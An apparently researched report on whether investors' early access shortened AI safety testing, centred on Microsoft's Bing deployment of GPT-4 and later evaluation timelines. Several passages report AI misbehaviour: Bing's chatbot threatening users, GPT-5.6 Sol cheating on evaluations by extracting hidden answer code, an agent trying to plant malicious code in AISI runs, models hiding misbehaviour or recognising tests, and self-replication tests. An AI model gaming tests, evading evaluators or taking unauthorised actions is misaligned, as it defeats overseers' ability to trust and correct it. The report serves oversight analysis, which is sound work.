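| **Investor's rival models** | The developer moves a launch forward after learning of the investor's plans | Launch dates stay the same |
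| **Secure capital** | Tests get longer after a large investment | The money goes into training and tests stay the same |
| **Extra testers** | The investor's findings lead to fixes before launch | The findings arrive after the decision to launch |
| **Second review** | The partner delays or changes a model the developer has approved | The partner relies on the developer's results |
| **Launch held for the partner** | Testing continues while the partner prepares | The testers move to another project |

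Any of several pressures could shorten the same test, and comparing models would help show which one did. A fixed computing bill should affect every major launch. A joint launch should affect only the models that the partner is building into its products, and a revenue deadline should matter only for the few months before it passes.

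## What happened when Microsoft received GPT-4 before its release?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, Microsoft built the model into a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. It tested the chatbot on users in India in November 2022 and launched it more widely in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI's release. The case is unusually well documented because reporters covered the chatbot's strange replies and former OpenAI staff later described the Indian test.

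| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **Summer 2022** | OpenAI shares its next model with Microsoft |
| **August 2022** | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside testers |
| **November 2022** | Microsoft tests its chatbot on users in India; one complains on 23 November |
| **7 February 2023** | Microsoft launches the new Bing without naming the model behind it |
| **Later in February 2023** | Users report threats and other strange replies; Microsoft limits the length of chats |
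| **10 March 2023** | OpenAI staff attack the launch version of GPT-4 to find weaknesses |
| **14 March 2023** | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| **June 2024** | A former OpenAI researcher's complaint about Bing appears in the press; Microsoft denies it |
| **April 2026** | The New Yorker describes the Indian test in detail |
| **7 May 2026** | A former OpenAI employee testifies about the test in court |

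### How OpenAI tested the model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes before the launch. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. The experts worked with an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and with later versions that had some of the protections OpenAI was developing.

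The early version of GPT-4 could help someone plan an attack or find websites selling illegal goods. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, partly by having GPT-4 grade replies against written rules. The company warned that its protections were still "brittle in some cases".

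This work continued almost until the launch. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, though they had already tested several similar versions. People who used GPT-4 through Bing in November or February therefore probably had a less finished model than the one OpenAI released.

OpenAI also feared a race in which developers lowered their safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety. It then asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans might affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the pressure to race.

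### What Microsoft did with its early access

Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president in charge of Bing, wrote in *Building the New Bing* (2023) that OpenAI shared its next-generation model with Microsoft in summer 2022. Microsoft thus had a version of GPT-4 at about the time its training ended. Ribas said that seeing the model led the team to explore how to build it into Bing, so product work also seems to have started early.

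Other companies also had access before the launch. OpenAI mentions conversations with "launch partners", who found that GPT-4 made some applications easier to build. A developer may want partners to have products ready whether or not they are investors. Microsoft's position was different mainly because its licence let it put OpenAI's models into its own products, and because it was the first to make GPT-4 available to the public.

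Microsoft's researchers also studied the model while OpenAI was still developing it. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Eldan and colleagues (2023) tested an early, text-only version. They didn't know exactly what was in the training data and couldn't rule out that it included the answers to standard tests, so they invented unusual tasks instead. For example, they asked the model to prove, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to find a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

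In another test, the researchers asked the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. They repeated the request three times over a month, and the drawings became more sophisticated as OpenAI refined the model. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI, though it was weak at planning ahead and often failed to notice its own mistakes.

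The study shows that Microsoft's researchers could use successive versions of an unreleased model for weeks, though without full details of its training data. They mainly examined how capable the model was, which is useful to know before a launch. But they published the study about a week after OpenAI released the model, and it is unclear what they told OpenAI beforehand or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

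### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to review models like GPT-4 before the public could use them. Microsoft described the board in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in late 2023. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required such a review.

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably includes use in a partner's product. Staff from both companies then documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including by adversarial testing and, where appropriate, third-party testing. The review also covered the model's capabilities.

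Microsoft then ran a second review of its own, testing the model inside the finished product. Such a review can catch problems that the product introduces, for example when it lets users hold much longer conversations than the model's testers did.

Microsoft didn't name the board's members, so the number from each company is unclear. It is also unclear what happened when they disagreed. If the board could only advise, OpenAI's members couldn't have stopped a Microsoft launch. If it needed both companies to agree, either could have delayed the other.

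Microsoft said GPT-4 was among the models the board reviewed, but gave no date for the review. The review could therefore have come before OpenAI released GPT-4 but too late for the test in India.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* recounts a claim, reported by the New Yorker, that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and reportedly found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. The timing suggests that the model was GPT-4. This episode is separate from the Indian test, but both suggest that the directors could not rely on Altman to tell them when a review was incomplete.

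### The test in India

Microsoft had tested chatbots in India long before GPT-4 existed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had started testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The code name Sydney was also several years old, so a user who used "Sydney" in 2022 could have reached any of several models.

By November 2022 Microsoft was testing the chatbot, Sydney, on the public in India and apparently also in Indonesia, according to The Decoder. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), whose title quotes one of the chatbot's replies, reports that an Indian user complained about its behaviour on 23 November. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing, but this does not establish whether the Indian version used GPT-4.

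Microsoft eventually confirmed that too. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker's investigation and Microsoft's changing response, reports that OpenAI advised against the test in India and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint safety board.

Microsoft's confirmation is the best evidence that GPT-4 was involved, because the company had earlier denied this and gained nothing by admitting it. But according to Madhyamam Online, Microsoft confirmed only that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The claim that Microsoft skipped a required review comes from several people who worked at OpenAI, some of whom may have heard it from the same colleagues.

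The accounts also differ on who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam Online writes that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps the staff who dealt with Microsoft knew and the directors did not.

In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes a New Yorker passage that would fit this explanation. An employee stopped Tasha McCauley, then a director, as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident "just was kind of completely ignored".

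It is unclear how many people used GPT-4 in India, which version they had and what safeguards Microsoft had added. A test on a few hundred people would carry much less risk than a national launch. Microsoft may also have thought a limited test did not count as a "release" and so did not need the board's approval. But even a small test gives outsiders access to the model, and a later review cannot protect them.

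### The Bing launch and "Sydney"

Microsoft launched the new Bing on Tuesday 7 February 2023 (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. Neuron Makers argues that the timing was deliberate. Microsoft said only that Bing used a next-generation OpenAI model, then admitted in March that it had been GPT-4 from the start.

Microsoft did test this version before launch. By its own account, it first worked with OpenAI on test attacks against the underlying model. A team from several disciplines then carried out many rounds of tests on the chatbot, and other testers looked for problems that ordinary users might meet. Microsoft added classifiers, content filters, links to sources and standing instructions to guide the model's behaviour. It also released the chatbot in stages so that it could fix problems before giving more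 people access.

Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article, according to which OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, apparently because the model gave inconsistent answers. If the report is accurate, OpenAI wanted more time, but Microsoft, its investor, launched the chatbot anyway.

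Within days, users were posting alarming replies from the chatbot. The Decoder reported that it had threatened people and told them about its consciousness. In a conversation that made the front page of the New York Times, the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such conversations were part of the learning process.

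Microsoft limited each chat to five turns because the trouble tended to come in long conversations, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Microsoft could make this change to the product quickly, without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model. But the limit also suggests that neither company's tests had prepared Microsoft for how the chatbot would behave in long chats.

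Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for consumer marketing, defended public testing that month, saying "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab," according to NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He was partly right, because millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers never think of. However, Microsoft had already tested the chatbot on the public in India, where it had drawn a similar complaint more than two months earlier.

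The Decoder concluded that Microsoft knew of the flaws and launched anyway. That is plausible, but one user's complaint does not show that the people who approved the launch had seen it. They may also have thought a newer version had fixed the problem.

The replies were disturbing, but there is no sign that they gave anyone a new ability to cause serious harm. Thezvi suggests that the episode had a more lasting effect because text about Sydney has entered later models' training data. A developer cannot easily undo this because the conversations and articles are spread across the internet. The widely reported February launch probably contributed much more of this text than the Indian test did.

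When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, it said the model's guardrails would be harder for users to get past than its predecessor's (Fortune, 2023). Bing's users had already had access to a version of GPT-4 for 35 days.

### How the Indian test became public

In June 2024, about 19 months after the Indian test, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo alleged to the New York Times that Microsoft had released GPT-4 without proper testing. He was the first to make this allegation publicly. He had helped organise an open letter in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about AI's risks.

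According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the complaint was that some staff thought Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing without adequate testing. Microsoft denied this. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online.

Platformer was unimpressed, noting that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. That was reasonable at the time, since Kokotajlo was reporting what colleagues believed and the company had contradicted it. Microsoft's later confirmation makes the complaint much more credible.

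The delay also makes it harder to draw conclusions from a lack of reports about other models. Staff at both companies knew about the test in India, and users there had complained publicly, yet outsiders could not confirm which model was involved. If a partner had quietly used a model that behaved well, there would have been no strange replies to investigate.

### What witnesses said in Musk v. OpenAI

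The test came up in court in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk presented himself to the jury as a champion of AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had accepted a for-profit company when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyers therefore had a reason to choose witnesses who would make OpenAI look careless.

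One of these witnesses, Rosie Campbell, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. On 7 May Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Campbell had joined OpenAI in 2021 and so was there when this happened, which makes the testimony stronger than an outsider's account, though it is unclear whether Campbell dealt with the board directly.

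Campbell offered the test as an example of how OpenAI had changed. Campbell told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products over the years, Piedmont Exedra reported. At the end of 2024, OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, which studied the risks of AGI, and Campbell left. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products need large amounts of computing power, which Microsoft supplied, but said OpenAI did not necessarily need that computing power to achieve its mission.

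The jury also saw parts of a recorded deposition by McCauley. When McCauley became a director in 2018, OpenAI seemed "structured to resist pressure from investors", but this depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. McCauley said the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". If the directors did not know about the Indian test, they could not have asked Microsoft to stop it.

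Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also contended at the trial that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. This allegation concerns OpenAI's own conduct, so it is not further evidence about Microsoft or India.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, was asked to assume that the allegation was true. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. The same reasoning would apply to the test in India. If a company can skip a review whenever it expects the result to be harmless, it may also skip one when that expectation is wrong.

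The verdict was based on time limits, so the trial did not establish whether any of these accounts was correct. The testimony is still useful as sworn evidence, but no court has ruled on who broke which safety rule.

### Did Microsoft's access shorten the testing?

The length of GPT-4's testing depends on whether we count up to when Microsoft's users got the model or when OpenAI's did. OpenAI gave only the month in which training ended, so the figures below are ranges.

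| First users | Time since the end of training |
|---|---|
| **People in India, by 23 November 2022** | 12–16 weeks |
| **Users of the new Bing, from 7 February 2023** | 23–27 weeks |
| **OpenAI's own users, from 14 March 2023** | 28–32 weeks |

Microsoft seems to have begun building with GPT-4 in 2022, while OpenAI was still making large changes to it. By the strictest measure, then, OpenAI had no time to test the finished model before Microsoft got access. OpenAI's testers continued working after that, so they could not finish before Microsoft got the model, but they did not necessarily have less time to test it.

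There is little evidence that Microsoft cut short OpenAI's testing of GPT-4. OpenAI kept testing for five weeks after the Bing launch. The reported disagreements were over Microsoft's own plans for India and Bing, and OpenAI is said to have advised against both. Neither account describes Microsoft asking OpenAI to drop a test or release GPT-4 sooner.

Microsoft may still have influenced the release date indirectly, because OpenAI had less to gain from waiting once Bing offered GPT-4. If OpenAI had waited until September 2023, as its forecasters' reasoning suggested, Bing would have kept offering the model, so the delay would have done less to calm the race and would have sent customers to Microsoft. It is unknown whether this affected OpenAI's decision, and competition from Google could have had the same effect.

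Microsoft may have cut its own testing short. It launched its chatbot a day after Google's announcement and reportedly against OpenAI's advice, and the chatbot's behaviour suggests that more testing of long conversations would have helped. If so, however, the investor was hurrying its own product, and a developer could test its model for as long as it liked and still not protect the investor's users.

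### Did Bing open a second route to users?

The evidence for a parallel deployment path is much stronger. People in India used GPT-4 through Microsoft's product about 16 weeks before OpenAI released it and, if the former staff are right, before the joint board had completed its review. This is about as clear an example as one could expect, because OpenAI's months of further testing could not protect people who were already using the model.

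The February launch is a less clear example. Microsoft had tested the model with OpenAI, so OpenAI probably knew a good deal about its behavior. The board may also have approved it by then. Still, Microsoft chose the launch date, and Bing's users depended on Microsoft's filters, instructions and chat limits. These users did not have the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI's staff tested on 10 March.

Early access may also have made OpenAI's release safer. Microsoft's staff helped look for weaknesses in the model, and the problems with Sydney became public about a month before OpenAI's launch. OpenAI wrote that it had applied lessons from earlier deployments to GPT-4, but did not say whether Bing was one of them. If it was, some of those lessons came from members of the public who did not know which model they were using.

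## Has safety testing become shorter, and are investors' terms the cause?

Safety testing seems to have become shorter since GPT-4, though not steadily. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Outside evaluators of later models have usually had between three working days and four weeks. Staff and reporters have blamed competition and OpenAI's own launch plans, and no published account links a particular shortened test to an investor's launch date.

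### Testing times since GPT-4

The fullest list of testing times is by miclchen, who quotes evaluators' reports and system cards (the safety reports developers publish with their models). An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list omits models with no reported testing time, so it may not represent the industry. The table below adds newer cases and findings by the Washington Post and the Financial Times. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

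| Model and launch | What the figure covers | Time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4**, March 2023 | All safety work before launch | Six months | OpenAI |
| **GPT-4o**, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers' work before launch | About 2.5 months | OpenAI gave the dates |
| **GPT-4o**, May 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risks | One week | Washington Post |
| **o1-preview**, September 2024 | METR's access | 6 days | METR |
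| **GPT-4.5**, February 2025 | METR's access to an earlier version | 7 days | OpenAI |
| **Recent OpenAI models**, as of April 2025 | Time for staff and outside groups to run tests | Days | Financial Times |
| **o3 and o4-mini**, April 2025 | METR's work | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI and METR respectively |
| **GPT-5**, August 2025 | METR's access before launch | Four weeks | METR |
| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Max**, November 2025 | METR's work | Two weeks | METR |
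| **GPT-5.5**, April 2026 | Biosecurity tests by SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol**, June 2026 | METR's evaluation | Not stated | METR |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet**, February 2025 | Most of METR's work | One week | METR |
| **Claude Sonnet 4**, May 2025 | Outside evaluators' access | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5**, September 2025 | AISI's access before launch | At most a week | Anthropic |
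| **Claude Opus 4.5**, November 2025 | AISI's and CAISI's tests | 8 days and one week | Anthropic |
| **Claude Opus 4.6**, February 2026 | AISI's and CAISI's tests | 3 working days and one week | Anthropic |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1**, September 2026 | AISI's access before launch | None | Financial Times |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro**, February 2024 | Outside groups' access | "A number of weeks" | Google |

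These figures do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o lasted two and a half months if we include the outside red-teamers, who worked on successive snapshots from early March 2024, but the tests for catastrophic risks took one week.

The same problem affects the comparison between GPT-4's six months and the "days" reported in 2025. The six months covered research, testing and repairs, while the days were how long particular groups had to run their tests. OpenAI did not say how long any of GPT-4's outside testers used the model. The real decline was therefore probably smaller than it looks.

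### How OpenAI fitted the GPT-4o tests into a week

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for judging whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Three people anonymously told The Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

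A member of the preparedness team gave the Post a milder account, saying that a week had been enough to finish the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had done dry runs beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the advisers who review test results for OpenAI's leaders that they would have little time to do so.

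In April, the team had agreed on a fallback plan with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, but it also suggests that the leaders were more willing to change the model than the launch date.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. OpenAI held back some multimedia features to keep working on their safety and promised to allow more time in future.

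This is the best-documented case of shortened testing, because OpenAI's own staff accepted that the schedule was too tight. The Post traced the deadline to OpenAI's leaders and did not report that Microsoft had asked for it. Jan Leike, who had led one of the company's safety teams, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Microsoft sold those products too, so its plans may have influenced the deadline, but nobody has said publicly that they did.

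### Testing times in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the tests described the change and said the company also put fewer resources into reducing risks. One current tester called the practice "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* links the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI.

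When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. This is a poor answer to a complaint about testing time, because a company can follow every rule in the framework and still rush the tests.

The testers' complaints are consistent with the time METR had recently been given, which was six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5. But OpenAI then allowed more time. METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for two to three weeks, and it first got access to GPT-5 four weeks, or 20 business days, before the launch. The EU's voluntary code suggests a period of 20 business days.

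METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the extra access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. Her account seems inconsistent with a continuous decline in safety testing. METR's next evaluation of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, took two weeks.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators about a week with most models for which a figure is available. It described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, the shortest access in the table except for Mythos 5.1, which AISI did not receive before launch.

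Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, also examined Opus 4.6. It received one version 12 days before launch and another two days later. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop. Anthropic launched the model without Apollo's assessment, although its own staff and other evaluators had tested it.

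### Testing in late 2026

For some recent models, evaluators' access is better documented than the time they had for testing. METR (2026) tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and told it about misbehaviour the company had seen internally. METR did not say how long it had the model.

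METR's biggest problem was that Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to half. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Another week with the same tests might not have narrowed that range.

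Even months of testing before a release might not answer some questions. METR warned that developers could be training models to hide misbehaviour better, and said evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to rule this out. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists broader risk assessments in early 2026 and again from August to October. Such work can continue between launches, so the time an evaluator has before a launch is now a less complete measure of outside scrutiny.

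OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed any conclusions, but it cautioned the public against treating its evaluation as formal oversight.

UK officials, meanwhile, have lost access to models before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing, and that it did give access to similar US organisations. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get new models from either company.

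AISI's earlier tests had been useful. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI had turned off some safeguards, so these runs do not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

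The US government has asked for more time. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary scheme to let officials examine a powerful model for up to 30 calendar days (about 20 business days) before the developer released it to "other trusted partners". A rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

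The administration finished the scheme in August but does not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials want versions as close to launch-ready as possible. If developers comply, the government could have more time with a near-final model than most of the outside evaluators in the table had. It is unclear how many of the 30 days officials use.

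### Do partners get models before safety evaluators?

Commercial partners have sometimes received a model at the same time as outside safety evaluators, or earlier, and been allowed to put it to practical use. In the table below, "partners" includes companies with no known stake in the developer.

| Model | Partners' access | Evaluators' access |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | Microsoft had it from summer 2022 and built it into Bing | OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 |
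| **GPT-5** | Microsoft's red team attacked several versions over several weeks | METR tested it from four weeks before launch |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others used it for security work from April 2026 | AISI published an evaluation in April; the European Commission agreed terms for access by 1 June |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | About 20 approved customers used it from June 2026 | METR published its evaluation on the day of the limited release |
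| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | Approved US organisations used it from September 2026 | US organisations had access before launch; AISI did not |

Microsoft's access to GPT-4 was the most extensive, because Microsoft could build a product with the model while OpenAI was still changing it. For GPT-5, only the work of Microsoft's red team is public. Its product teams may have received the model at the same time, later, or not until launch.

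Mythos Preview is an unusual case because Anthropic thought the model was too dangerous for general release. Anthropic instead gave it to a group of companies and organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The group included all four investor-partners, but it also included the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, and more than 40 additional organisations also got access. Security therefore seems to explain Anthropic's choices better than investment does.

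Amazon also distributed the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that only organisations on an initial list could use it there. Amazon's engineers presumably had to install the model before offering it, but it is unclear whether they did so before AISI began its tests.

AISI could attack the model in ways that an ordinary customer could not. In AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that European authorities had "almost no visibility" into the system at that stage. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the European Commission confirmed an agreement for access only on 1 June. So all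 four investor-partners were using the model weeks before one of the world's main AI regulators could examine it.

By the summer, the US government had begun to influence who could use new models early. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI did not name these customers, so Microsoft may or may not have been one of them.

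In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration was taking over decisions about who gets early access to AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions, often favouring major business customers. A copy of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases.

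The government's list of trusted partners is secret. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how a company joins it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in meetings about the scheme, but their attendance does not establish that Nvidia is on the list. An investor could now, in principle, get early access to a model through a government programme, even if its contract with the developer gave it no such right.

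The June order at least puts government testing before use by other trusted partners. It does not mention the engineers who install a model on an investor's cloud and might need a copy during those 30 days.

### Are investors' terms the cause?

Google, Meta and xAI would make a useful comparison because none of them has an outside cloud investor with rights like Microsoft's. If they tested their models as briefly as OpenAI did, competition in general would be a more likely explanation for short tests than investors' terms.

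Few testing periods are available for comparison. miclchen's list gives only one for Google, "a number of weeks" with a model from early 2024, and none for Meta or xAI. METR's 12 published reports on evaluations it carried out in partnership with developers all cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI may have had equally hurried tests, or much longer ones, without publishing the dates.

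In 2025, OpenAI generally gave its evaluators more time than Anthropic did, even though Microsoft has had far broader rights to OpenAI's models than Amazon or Google is known to have to Anthropic's. OpenAI gave METR between one and four weeks, while Anthropic usually gave its evaluators about one week. If such rights were the main cause of short tests, OpenAI's evaluators should have had less time.

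This is modest evidence against the idea that access rights shorten tests. The evaluators were not always the same, and their access covers only part of a developer's testing. Anthropic also sells Claude through three clouds, so it may be under pressure to launch everywhere at once even though no investor has a licence as broad as Microsoft's.

OpenAI gave METR seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. Microsoft's known rights to OpenAI's models did not change between those dates, so the contract alone cannot explain the difference. Microsoft's product plans might explain it, if Microsoft wanted GPT-4.5 more urgently than GPT-5. To check this, we would need to know when Microsoft's product teams received each model and what launch dates they were working towards, but the companies publish neither.

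There is no direct evidence that investors caused any of the short safety tests. Staff who described the rushed tests of GPT-4o linked them to a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders, and reports of the 2025 cuts to testing emphasised competition from rival developers. Even with GPT-4, OpenAI continued testing after Microsoft had launched the new Bing.

Neither newspaper reported that Microsoft had demanded shorter tests. This is some evidence against the claim, because some of the people who spoke to the newspapers might have known of such a demand, and reporters would have had good reason to publish it. But testers often learn only that a launch date has been set, and their managers may not tell them why.

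### Other reasons for shorter tests

Developers can now automate much of safety testing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used AI models to write attacks and change tactics mid-conversation in response to Astra's answers. It also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to look for misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Human testers could hardly do that in a few weeks, so a shorter test in 2026 may cover more than a longer one did in 2023.

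Automation helps most when testers already know what to look for. OpenAI tested whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks by generating half the prompts in one set of tests with an attacker it had not used in training. But people still have to think of new dangers and design ways to measure them, and Apollo did not have time to do this for Opus 4.6. OpenAI also acknowledged that its results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested.

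More frequent releases also leave less time to test each model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Astra in September, so six months of testing for each would have meant testing all three at once. If a new model is similar to the last one, evaluators can reuse many of their earlier conclusions.

In 2025, METR built on its earlier work on GPT-5 to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were very unlikely to create the dangers it was studying unless progress sped up sharply. That earlier work may explain why the new evaluation took two weeks instead of three.

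A small update can still introduce new weaknesses. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI distinguishes between safety testing for frontier models and for fine-tuned models such as GPT-4.1. A researcher at the security company SplxAI doubted that the difference matters much to customers, who may reuse their old instructions with the new model. The researcher's team needed four to five hours to write instructions that worked well with GPT-4.1.

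Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not say in its safety overview how long the tests took, but its decision to delay Astra suggests that it allows more time when it thinks a model is more dangerous.

Finally, testers can start on earlier versions of a model. METR tested an unfinished GPT-4.5, AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5. This leaves fewer tests for the last weeks before launch, though the released version may behave differently from the one tested.

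OpenAI also does some checks before its own staff use a model widely. After Astra's alignment tests, OpenAI restricted its use for an initial period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. The dates on which outside evaluators received a model don't show these internal checks, so a developer could be testing for longer even as outside evaluators get less time.

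These explanations fit the models of 2025 and 2026 better than they fit GPT-4o. OpenAI's team had already tested an earlier version of GPT-4o and rehearsed the remaining tests, but still found a week too short. The launch date seems to have been the main constraint.

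## Do investors' products create a second route to users with its own safety checks?

Bing's users in 2023 depended on Microsoft's safeguards because Microsoft launched GPT-4 before OpenAI did. Today people reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through several companies' services, and the safety checks still differ from one service to another. Microsoft runs its own filters and misuse reviews on the OpenAI models it sells, and OpenAI doesn't see what customers write there. Anthropic's real-time filters apply to its strongest models on every cloud, but Amazon investigates suspicious use on its Bedrock service.

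### How much of Anthropic's business goes through the clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run marketplaces where business customers buy other companies' software and pay for it on their cloud bill. Sales through these marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported, citing the prospectus. The revenue totals below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The shares for 2024 and 2025 come from a confidential draft that Reuters obtained, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙).

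| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through clouds | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | $41 million | 11% | $5 million |
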